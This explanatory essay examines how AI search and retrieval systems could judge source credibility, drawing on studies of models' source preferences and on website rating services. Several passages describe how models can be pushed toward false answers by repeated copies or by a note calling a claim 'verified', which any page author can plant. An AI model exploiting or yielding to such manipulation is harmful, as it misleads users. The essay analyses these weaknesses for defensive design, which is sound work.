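# Should AI retrieval systems judge credibility by platform, publisher or individual author?

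## What does it mean for a retrieval system to judge credibility?

Many AI systems now search the web or a private collection of documents before answering a question. They pass the most promising pages to a language model, which writes an answer from them, usually with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It gives the model newer or more specialised facts than its training did, but it also makes the answer depend on the retrieved pages. Those pages disagree with one another, some are wrong, and a few are written to mislead, so the system needs some way of deciding how far to trust each one. Trusting them all equally is one way, but it assumes that the source does not matter.

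A retrieval system judges credibility when it estimates how likely a page is to be right. It can base that estimate on the website that carries the page, the organisation that edits it, the person who wrote it, or the claim itself. For much of the web the choice makes little difference, because a good newspaper mostly employs careful reporters who mostly write true things, but it matters when the same person writes in several places.

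A hypothetical epidemiologist finds that last winter's flu vaccine halved hospital admissions among people over 65 in her region. She publishes the finding in the same words in a national newspaper, on Substack (a service that hosts newsletters by thousands of writers), and on a website she runs under her own domain.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a user asks how well last winter's vaccine protected older people. The system turns the question into one or more searches, which return a pool of candidate pages. A common way to find them is to convert the question and each page into long lists of numbers, which place texts on similar subjects close together. The system then gives each page a score for its similarity to the question, and pages on the same subject score close to 1. In the next step, called reranking, the system reorders the candidates, often using information that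 the first search did not use, and keeps the top handful. The model reads those pages and writes the answer, which the interface shows with links to the pages cited.

Commercial tools follow this outline but leave more of the decisions to the model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude decides whether to search, the service runs the search and returns the results, and this cycle can repeat several times before Claude writes an answer with citations. In newer versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results before it reads them, with the stated aim of keeping what is relevant. OpenAI offers a similar tool, in which the model can open a page from the results and search within it.

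Each result from Anthropic's tool includes a web address, a title, the page's age and its content, but no author field. To take the epidemiologist's name into account, the model has to find it in the page's text, whereas the address has its own field. That is probably one reason why it is so much easier to build a system that judges credibility by website than one that judges it by author.

### Four places where trust can enter

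The bluntest method is to exclude sources before the model sees them. A developer using OpenAI's tool can allow up to 100 domains (registered web addresses such as example.com) or block up to 100. OpenAI's sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five sites, including the medical index PubMed, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. It would exclude all three of the epidemiologist's pages, including the newspaper article. Anthropic's lists can also specify one section of a site, such as example.com/blog, but they too filter by address, not by author.

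Reranking is gentler in principle, because a page from a doubtful source stays in the pool and only ranks lower. But if the page falls below the cutoff, the model never receives it, and the user can't tell that it was nearly included.

A system can instead keep the documents and tell the model about their sources. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) does this in addition to reranking. Its system estimates a trust score for every document from user feedback and from the links between documents. It makes the scores more similar for documents that share a source or support each other, and less similar for documents that conflict. The system uses the scores to choose which documents the model will read, then prints each score beside its document and instructs the model to rely more on documents with higher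 scores. The earlier *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) labeled documents as high, medium or low in credibility and trained the model on about 15,000 examples to use the labels.

Telling a model which sources to prefer may have only a weak effect on what it cites. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, studied a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. In web-search mode, the prompt told the model to prefer reputable sources and gave it a list of trusted domains. Adding the list raised the share of citations to those domains from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. The study covers one service in Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers and relatively little web content, and a longer list or a different model might do better.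 But a developer who needs a guarantee that the model will use trusted sources should not rely on a prompt to provide it.

The last opportunity comes after the model has written the answer, when the interface can label it. The simplest label is a citation, which OpenAI requires developers to show as a prominent, clickable link. Its tool can also return every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites. A fuller label might name the type of source or show an expert's rating, an option that Einarsson and colleagues discuss along with its drawbacks. Labelling respects readers' judgement by leaving the decision to them, but it also relies on that judgement. Einarsson and colleagues point out that people were poor judges of online sources long before language models, and that a composed answer removes even the ranked list of links they could inspect in a search engine.

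### Four things to trust

Here, a platform is a service, such as Substack, Medium or Reddit, that hosts many people's writing without editing it. A publisher, such as a newspaper or a scientific journal, selects and edits what it publishes and takes responsibility for it. The author is the person who wrote the page. A claim is a single statement, such as "the vaccine halved admissions", that is true or false regardless of who makes it.

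Retrieval systems use a domain as a stand-in for the platform, publisher or author because software can read it from the link. This works well enough when one publisher owns one domain. It works badly on Substack, where writers have subdomains of a shared domain. For a self-hosted newsletter, meaning a newsletter or blog that one writer runs under their own domain, the platform, publisher and author are the same person.

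The epidemiologist's finding therefore fares differently under each scheme, although its wording never changes.

| What the system rates | Newspaper article | Substack post | Page on her own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site or platform | The newspaper site's score | Substack's score, shared with every writer there | No history, so a default score |
| Publisher | The newspaper's score, since its editors chose the piece | No publisher to rate | She publishes herself, with no editor |
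| Author | Her own record | Her own record | Her own record |
| Claim | The evidence for the finding | The evidence for the finding | The evidence for the finding |

The bottom two rows look fairer because they treat identical text identically, but they are harder to fill in. To rate the author, the system has to establish that three bylines belong to one woman and then find enough of her past claims to score. To rate the claim, it has to find evidence about hospital admissions that does not come from her. The publisher row also reflects editorial checks, which the other rows leave out. An editor at the newspaper may have sent the draft to another epidemiologist before printing it, and nobody did that for the Substack post. A reader who had not checked the claim therefore had more reason to believe the newspaper's copy, even though the text was the same.

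### The simplest formula

Once a system has a view of the source, it must combine that view with relevance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, who tried the method on a small health corpus, multiply the two:

score = similarity × credibility weight

The credibility weight is a number by which a retrieval system raises or lowers a document because of its source. In one system, the weight depends on the type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated pages and 0.35 for unknown sources. Its designers set these values by hand, as reasonable assumptions about health information, and do not claim they are the best.

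If a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and a journal paper has 0.60, the post scores 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the paper ranks higher with 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. To outrank a paper, a blog post needs more than 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 times the paper's similarity. Since similarity cannot exceed 1, no blog post can outrank a paper whose similarity is above about 0.53. Weights that look like a mild preference can therefore exclude a type of source over much of the similarity range.

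By the same arithmetic, if all three of the epidemiologist's pages have a similarity of 0.80, the newspaper article scores 0.60. The Substack post scores 0.40 if the system classifies it as a blog and 0.32 if it classifies it as a user-generated page. Her own site scores 0.40 as a blog but 0.28 if the system cannot tell what it is. The highest score is more than twice the lowest for the same paragraphs, and part of the gap depends on a classification unrelated to her or her data.

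Weighting also cannot add a page that the first search missed. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon fetch three times as many documents as they intend to keep, because a system that fetched only five and reordered them would still end up with the same five. If the system fetches fifteen, weighting can move a trustworthy page from twelfth place into the final five, but not one from twentieth place, because the system never fetched it.

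Li and Chen add the two quantities instead of multiplying them, scoring each document as α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much trust counts. Suppose a journal paper that is barely relevant to the question, with a similarity of 0.10 and a trust score of 0.95, is compared with the blog post above. Under multiplication, the paper scores 0.095 and the post 0.40. Under addition with α at 0.7, the paper scores 0.695 and the post 0.59, so the paper ranks higher despite being mostly off topic. The same happens with these two documents whenever α is above about 0.61. Addition penalizes a relevant page less for coming from a source with a very low trust score, whereas multiplication would push it to the bottom. But addition needs a sensible α or a first search that has already removed off-topic pages.

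### Grading the source and the information separately

Neither formula contains a term for whether the particular claim is plausible or confirmed by others, unless the trust score already includes it. Intelligence services address this problem by grading the source and the information separately. The British Admiralty developed the scheme during the Second World War, and NATO members still use it. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine on intelligence, describes the grades. Analysts give the source a letter, from A (completely reliable) through C (fairly reliable) to E (unreliable). They give the information a number, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) through 3 (possibly true) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 fall outside these rankings and mean that the analyst has too little to go on to grade the source or the information.

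An improbable report from a usually reliable source gets B5, and a confirmed report from an unreliable one gets E1. The doctrine requires analysts to grade the source and the information separately, because a good source can make an honest mistake or fall under hostile control, and a bad source is occasionally right. A single credibility weight loses this distinction. Averaging the grades would put both B5 and E1 somewhere in the middle, but an analyst would need an explanation for the B5 report and could probably use the E1 report.

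The F and the 6 matter as much as the other grades. The UK Ministry of Defence stresses that F6 means only that nobody yet has grounds for a judgement, not that the report is worthless. The table, by contrast, gives unknown sources a weight of 0.35, which is lower than the weight for user-generated pages. This treats ignorance as evidence against the source, so the epidemiologist's new website gets a low weight because it is unknown.

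The doctrine counts both media platforms and individual people as sources, so it does not settle which unit should get the letter. It bases reliability largely on a source's reporting history, while credibility is usually best assessed by corroboration, meaning agreement among sources that did not copy one another. It also warns against circular reporting, where one report travels by several routes and looks like several reports. For example, a system that counted agreeing pages would find three that support the epidemiologist's finding, although all three rest on one witness.

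It is less certain whether people can keep the two grades separate in practice. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, recounts a 1968 study of 695 ratings from US Army field exercises. The letter and number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of the ratings, and 75% of all ratings were B2. Some of this matching may be honest, since reliable sources do tend to supply true reports, but such a high share of B2s looks more like habit. The trained officers also departed from the instructor's answer much more often on the credibility of the information (about 49% of the time) than on the reliability of the source (15%), which suggests that grading claims directly may be harder than grading sources.

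### Reliability, authority, popularity and relevance

Computer scientists use the word "credibility" broadly. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024), a review of 175 papers, describes credibility assessment as combining many small signals, such as factuality, bias and the use of persuasion techniques, into one overall score. A single score is convenient, but it can be unclear which property it measures, and four properties are especially easy to confuse.

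Reliability is how often a source is right. The natural measure is its track record, the share of its past checkable claims that proved true. Authority is standing that comes from an office, a qualification or an institution. A health ministry has authority on vaccines even in a year when its figures are wrong, and a heart surgeon's authority does not extend to epidemiology. Popularity is how many people read, share or link to a source. Relevance is how well a page fits the question. An epidemiologist might have high authority, few readers, a track record that nobody has compiled, and a page that fits a user's question exactly.

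In the Icelandic study, experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency and fit to the question did not predict whether its sources were sound. Popularity and standing did not guarantee a citation either. Einarsson and colleagues found that none of the 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

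Researchers can also confuse these properties. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* labelled the texts in its training data "high", "medium" or "low" credibility using the retriever's relevance scores, which measure how well each text matches the question. A false page written to match the question closely would have received the label "high".

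## Which sources do language models already favour?

Even if a developer leaves out credibility weights and ranks pages on relevance alone, the system will still treat sources differently. The model reads each source's name along with the text, and it learned associations with many of those names in training. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) call the resulting tendency to favour information because of the name attached to it a latent source preference. "Preference" here means only that a model picks one option more often than another. This tendency affects results as a credibility weight would, but nobody deliberately taught it or chose its value, and a developer can discover it only by experiment.

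### Invented sources with conflicting facts

Such experiments have to isolate the effect of the source. If a model chooses a newspaper's claim over a blog's, the newspaper's text may simply be better, or the model may have learned the answer in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) ruled out both explanations by inventing all their material. They took descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of plausible but conflicting descriptions. For sources, they invented newspapers and government offices in fictional places, people with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

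The model reads both descriptions and chooses answer A or answer B. Schuster and colleagues first record the probability it gives to A when neither description has a source. They then attach a source to each and record the probability again:

preference for A's source = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives answer A 50% without sources, and 60% when A comes from a government office and answer B from a social media account, it prefers the office by 10 percentage points. The researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results, because models also favour answers based on their position.

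They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Every model preferred a fact with a source to a fact without one. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title gave a person only a slight advantage in most models. If another page contradicted the hypothetical epidemiologist's finding, these models would be more likely to favour her version in the newspaper than on Substack, and calling herself "Dr" would make little difference.

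The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they are old, and many are small, by the standards of late 2026. They also had to answer without reasoning first. A ranking of generic source types also may not hold for particular sources. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

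### Copies can outweigh sources

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government office against social media accounts that disagreed with it. When two accounts gave the same description in separate tables, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the probabilities moved by 34 points on average. When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the probabilities moved by only 6 points and the government's version stayed ahead. When one account's table appeared twice, they moved by 30 points and every model switched again. The models were responding mostly to the number of copies and hardly at all to the number of accounts behind them.

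Favouring repeated claims is a serious weakness in a system that reads web pages, because the web is full of copies. A search may return the same press release or forum post from five sites. Intelligence analysts learn to watch for circular reporting, where one source appears to be several, but these models are swayed by repetition even when it openly comes from the same source. Repeating a claim is also easy for anyone who wants to flood the results.

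Warning the models that repetition should not affect their answers helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried retraining one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They gave it pairs of descriptions with one description repeated, and trained it to bring its answers closer to those of a frozen copy of the original model, which was given the same pairs without the repetition. They used only newspapers and individuals as sources in training, then tested the retrained model on government offices and social media accounts.

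Combined with a prompt about credibility, the retraining cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 in comparisons between government offices and social media accounts. The original preference for government in those comparisons was only 3 points, about a tenth of the effect of repeating the social media claim. In comparisons between government and unattributed information, the repetition effect fell 79%, from 46 points to just under 10, while 73% of the preference for government remained.

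That is a good result for one small model on tidy data. But the training teaches a model to discount repeated text, which is different from recognising corroboration. Two pages sometimes agree because two people each checked the claim.

### Real names on equivalent text

An invented newspaper has no reputation, so tests that use one can only measure how models respond to its type. To study real reputations, Khan and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research abstracts or product listings with equivalent content, and varied the names attached. For news, they asked which story better met journalistic standards. They tried every pairing of names and counted how often the models chose each name. If only the text mattered, each name would be chosen about half the time.

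The larger models in the study had stronger preferences among sources, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another, perhaps because they learned from much the same web pages. Such preferences can be reasonable when two texts are equally good, since the source's name is then the only basis for choosing between them. A careful human editor might also choose the outlet with the better reputation.

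The preferences also depended on the subject, sometimes sensibly. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when Khan and colleagues attached its name to health papers, but 19% when the papers were on computer vision. The electronics retailer BestBuy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single rating for a whole website cannot vary by subject, so in this respect preferences that a model was not deliberately taught can be better than a rating that someone chose.

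It can also lose track of who is speaking. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its own name, but 53% under its handle on X and 51% under its X address. The publisher was the same in all three cases, yet moving it to a platform erased nearly all of its advantage. (An impostor with a convincing name could benefit from the opposite mistake.)

Khan and colleagues next tested articles whose text differed. They took three articles on each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from the left, the centre and the right. They asked the models to pick the best article with the outlets' names hidden, then with the names shown, then with the names swapped between articles. Showing the names changed the choices substantially. Swapping them changed the choices again, towards the favoured outlets, so an article with a right-leaning perspective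 could win if it appeared under a left-leaning or centrist name. For many of the models, the name clearly had a larger effect than the article, though whether this amounts to political bias is a separate question.

These models are also weak by current standards. Two are OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, and the other ten have between 1 and 15 billion parameters. The smallest showed little preference, which might suggest that the problem grows as models improve.

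### Does the preference survive in live search?

Newer evidence points that way. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models run their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests with specific requirements. Several of the models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, came out in 2026, although most are small or from their makers' cheaper ranges. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating them through every position in the list.

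All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others in each of the three areas. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other. When a model selected only one of the two, it selected the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, and 2% of the time if the sites were reversed. (Both figures are medians across models and areas.) For sites about which a model had no clear preference, the figure was 19%. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because a list of requirements leaves out things that a customer may care about, such as how a site handles refunds. But hiding the sources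 weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on an unchanged result made models select it more often.

Two further experiments by Song and colleagues suggest where such preferences come from. In the first, they trained models on pairs of results with the better one marked, and made one site the source of the better result more often. The models learned to favour the site itself. In the second, the researchers added facts missing from the search results, and the preference shrank. Models seem to use a site's reputation partly to fill gaps in the results, so designers may need to worry less about site names if their retrieval systems pass on fuller extracts.

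### Publisher or author?

None of these tests compares the effect of a publisher's name with that of an author's record. Academic papers allow this comparison because they come with both. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) kept each paper's title and abstract fixed and changed the journal or conference, the authors and their affiliations, and the number of citations. The author details included the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each.

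In 15,000 trial runs with three small models, they estimated how much each signal affected the recommendation.

| Signal | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Prestige of the journal or conference | 35% |
| Median h-index of the authors | 29% |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 19% |
| Citations of the paper | 14% |
| Prestige of the authors' institutions | 3% |

The publication venue is the strongest single signal, but the two author measures add up to 48%. These models responded to individuals when the prompt supplied a number for each one. An ordinary web page supplies no such number, which may be partly why models rely on the publisher elsewhere. However, an h-index measures how often other researchers cite someone and doesn't directly measure how often that person is right.

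Jinadu and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Swapping the details of high-status and low-status papers changed the recommendation in 39% of cases. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. But the changes tended to favour the paper with the more prestigious details.

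### Telling a model to ignore the source

Telling models to ignore a source's reputation works poorly. In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues told the models to set aside preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article. The choices barely changed, and sometimes the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. Jinadu and colleagues found that a mild instruction to disregard prestige made all three of the leading commercial models they tested more sensitive to prestige, but made most of the smaller models less sensitive. The instruction's key sentence lists the authors' fame, institutions, h-index and citations but omits the journal or conference, so it may not have reduced the influence of the strongest signal.

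Instructions can work better when they name something to look for. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price in choosing between Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Song and colleagues also reduced source preference with a prompt that countered preconceptions about particular sites. Developers might therefore get better results by asking the model to look for the sample size or the date of the data than by telling it to ignore the publisher.

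A model's explanation of its choices is not a reliable guide to which sources it favours. Jinadu and colleagues found that instructions removed mentions of prestige from the models' explanations much faster than they removed its effect on the recommendations. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour when facts conflicted.

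### Can models recognise authority?

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether language models favour the right sources, using three datasets. The first contains 10,000 web domains and their PageRank, a score that rises when important pages link to a site. The second contains 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, with a score based on how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about each. The third contains 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. The five models tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, are small, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and none is recent.

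The models could reproduce much of the PageRank order from the domain names alone. The best correlation was 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The best correlations were about 0.9 for films and basketball players, and 0.53 for songs.

Adding text from the websites often made the results worse. When the models scored ten domains at once, it lowered Qwen3-32B's correlation from 0.74 to 0.63 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long and varied texts dilute the model's attention and draw it towards style. Consistent with this, text did no such damage when the Qwen models scored one domain at a time. Text helped with pairs of domains that had similar PageRank, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy on them from 36% to 75% when it scored the two together.

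Another possible explanation is that PageRank is the wrong measure. It is based on links, and an extract from a page contains little evidence of how many other sites link to it. If a model reads a careful page on an obscure site and raises its score, the correlation with PageRank falls even though the model's judgement may have improved. Social media sites in the dataset have an average PageRank of 6.0, above government sites at 5.7 and educational sites at 5.6, yet Yao and colleagues plainly don't regard social media as more authoritative than government. They credit the models with better judgement for scoring government sites far above their PageRank, but call it overestimation when the models do the same for social media. Both verdicts are reasonable, but they rest on the researchers' own view of authority, which PageRank was supposed to replace.

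A more basic problem is that the data on players, films and songs test whether models can identify what is famous. The number of Wikipedia editions measures fame, and Yao and colleagues' prompts define authority as fame and public recognition. They present the data as a test of whether models recognise experts and institutions, but the results don't show whether a model can tell a good epidemiologist from a bad one.

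The 120 questions give better evidence, because they have correct answers. Without filtering, the models answered between 51% and 58% correctly, little better than guessing. When each model first scored the pages by their web addresses and kept only the top one, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Choosing the most relevant page instead made four of the five models less accurate. Yao and colleagues mixed pages from high-ranking and low-ranking sites and chose subjects that attract misinformation, which favours a filter based on the source. Still, on questions of this kind, even a small model's rough sense of which websites are respectable improved its accuracy.

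### The word "verified"

An unnamed source can influence a model. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with a note attributing a false answer to "the verified source". On questions that a model had answered correctly without the note, adding it made seven of the eight models switch to the false answer between 45% and 88% of the time. The effect was weakest when the note sounded tentative and strongest when it called the source verified.

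Several of these models are recent and widely used. GPT-5.4 gave up 45% of its correct answers and Grok-4.20 gave up 88%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave up only 0.6%, so the weakness is not inevitable, but Kumar and Chopra cannot explain why that model does better.

Developers have tried to stop models from agreeing with whatever users say, but this seems to do little to keep them from agreeing with sources. When the note came from a user claiming to be an expert, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 hardly changed their answers. In three open-weight models, Kumar and Chopra found separate patterns of internal activity for agreeing with sources and agreeing with users. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a false source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11.

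The test closest to retrieval put the false note inside a block of retrieved text. Four open-weight models then gave the wrong answer between 41% and 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 98% when the note was in the question itself. The error rate was lower in retrieved text, but still far too high. A system that prints a trust score beside each document, as Li and Chen's does, relies on the model giving weight to such labels, and the author of any web page can add a similar label by typing "verified".

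Removing a related internal pattern cut Qwen3.5's agreement with false sources on trivia questions from 43% to 5%. The removal had a smaller effect in three other open-weight models and almost none in Gemma-4. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models would still accept a correction from a source that was right.

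## How well do ratings of whole websites work?

Developers who don't want to depend on a model's untaught preferences can look up ratings made by people. A domain rating is a single credibility score for a whole website, and software can find it from a page's address alone. Two widely used suppliers are NewsGuard, a New York company founded by the media veterans Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a small North Carolina business owned by Dave Van Zandt, who is also its editor.

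### How NewsGuard scores a site

A NewsGuard analyst tests each site against nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists how many points each criterion is worth.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoids publishing significant false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly and regularly | 12.5 |
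| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with biographies or contact details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. If the analyst thinks the site fails a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment, and at least one senior editor and both chief executives review the result. A site with 75 points or more is at least "generally credible", one with 60 to 74 is "credible with exceptions", and NewsGuard considers anything below 60 unreliable. It describes satire sites and platforms but does not score them.

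Suppose a site fails the first criterion because it publishes serious falsehoods. NewsGuard lists publishing such falsehoods among the reasons for failing the second criterion, so the site would probably lose 40 points. If it passed everything else, it would still score 60 and count as credible with exceptions. A site that published nothing false but hid its owner, named neither its editor nor its writers, and had posted no corrections for years would lose 30 points and score 70. Real sites that publish falsehoods usually fail other criteria too, so the gap would normally be wider. But the score measures openness as well as reliability, so an accurate site can lose points for being anonymous.

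NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year once a site is a year old. The epidemiologist's own website might lose points on this criterion, because someone who writes ten cautious posts a year may have nothing to correct.

NewsGuard aims to review every rating at least once a year. Its *FAQ* reports more than 35,000 sources and some 50 analysts. If both figures are current, each analyst has about 700 sources to review a year, or roughly three every working day, so many of those reviews must be brief.

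### How Media Bias/Fact Check scores a site

A reviewer for Media Bias/Fact Check reads at least ten headlines and five full stories, and more if the source is large or inconsistent. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, the reviewer then marks the source from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) in four categories and combines the marks:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

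A source with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 scores 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which earns the label "mixed".

The first mark is mostly a count of uncorrected fact-check failures over the past five years, up to a maximum of ten. A track record would instead be the share of a site's articles that fail. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day and a newsletter that publishes one a week receive the same mark for four failures, although the newspaper has published about 1,400 times as many articles. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, so an obscure site may have a clean record because nobody has checked its articles.

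Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which gives a source up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for being close to the political centre, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. A source loses points if its country restricts the press. Sources with 6 or more points are rated as having high credibility.

A site with "high" factual reporting that is partisan, little read and new gets 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 points, or medium credibility. An outlet with "mixed" factual reporting that is centrist, widely read and old gets 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, or high credibility on points alone. The editor might overrule that result, since Media Bias/Fact Check automatically gives medium credibility to some outlets with better factual scores. Even so, a developer who uses this rating to measure reliability also rewards popularity, age and centrism.

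Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings can help a system avoid a hoax site, but they will rarely help it choose between two respectable sources. The site's *About This Data* shows that in July 2026 about half of the ratings were "high" (5,228 of roughly 10,600), and only 135 were "very high".

### Where AI products use the ratings

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would show scores inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, beside each source they cite. When ChatGPT cited the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension showed the agency's score of 15 out of 100. Only subscribers see the scores, and only after the model has used the source. They can see from the score that TASS is rated poorly, but not how the answer would have differed without TASS.

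A month later, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses the ratings to filter sources before the model reads them. It answers only from about 12,000 sites that the company considers reliable, including some single-author sites and Substack newsletters. It also uses a catalogue of 64,000 false claims, so even a company that sells site ratings supplements them with checks on individual claims. NewsGuard says that leading chatbots spread false claims on controversial subjects 35% of the time, but its announcement gives no comparable figure for its own chatbot.

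Other developers can build a small version of this, because model providers let them list domains to allow or block. Each developer has to choose the domains, and OpenAI's limit of 100 entries is less than 1% of the 12,000 sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable. Anthropic accepts either kind of list, but not both in the same request. Google's search tool accepts lists of blocked domains, according to documentation from the software company Posit.

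Blocking may also sometimes fail. A developer reported on OpenAI's developer forum that blocked domains appeared among the model's sources in 13 of 213 tests (*Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*). This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since, but developers who rely on a blocked list should check the returned sources.

### Who pays the raters

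NewsGuard sells subscriptions and licenses its data to technology platforms, AI companies, advertising firms and others. It says it takes no money from the publishers it rates. Its outside investors include the Knight Foundation and about twenty individuals. They have no part in the ratings, according to NewsGuard's *Investors*.

The chatbot complicates this arrangement. NewsGuard shares half of the revenue with the news publishers that the chatbot cites, and some publishers promote it to their readers in return for part of the subscription fees. The publishers are not buying ratings, but NewsGuard now has business partners among the sites it judges. (Whether its ratings are politically fair is a separate dispute.)

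Media Bias/Fact Check depends more on its readers for income. Its *Funding* page, last updated in 2023, lists membership fees as the largest source, followed by advertising and small donations. It has since begun to license its data too, according to its page *We are proud to be 100% Independent and 100% Human-Driven*.

### Agreement among raters

In 2023, Hause Lin, Jana Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. They found that the sets generally correlated highly, so developers have less need to decide which rater to believe. They then combined the sets into one that covers 11,520 domains. Some researchers already treat raters as interchangeable. The *Iffy Quotient Whitepaper v2* describes a University of Michigan index of sites that often publish misinformation. The index uses NewsGuard's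 ratings, and Media Bias/Fact Check's for sites that NewsGuard has not rated.

The raters share some of their evidence, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on fact checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines many rating lists on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives a 1 to every fact-checker the network certifies. A consensus built from such lists can count the same community's judgement several times.

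Raters also share ideas about what a trustworthy site looks like. Both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check reward a site for disclosing its owner and naming its authors. If those practices had little to do with accuracy, both raters would make the same mistakes and still agree just as closely.

In a direct test, fact-checkers would check claims sampled from many sites, without knowing which site each came from, to see whether highly rated sites had fewer errors. High correlations between ratings show that they don't just reflect one rater's opinion, but they can't substitute for this test.

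Untrained people may judge sources quite differently. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rate the sources of web pages while building the CONFACT dataset. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. Ge and colleagues suspect the annotators were responding to how well known the outlets were.

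### Most domains have no rating

Website ratings can't help a retrieval system judge sites that nobody has rated. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) collected 2.8 million Google results by running about 11,400 real queries as if from 243 countries. They compared ordinary results with the sources cited in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on Google's results page. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only 20.8% of the domains in ordinary results and 18.7% of those in AI Overviews.

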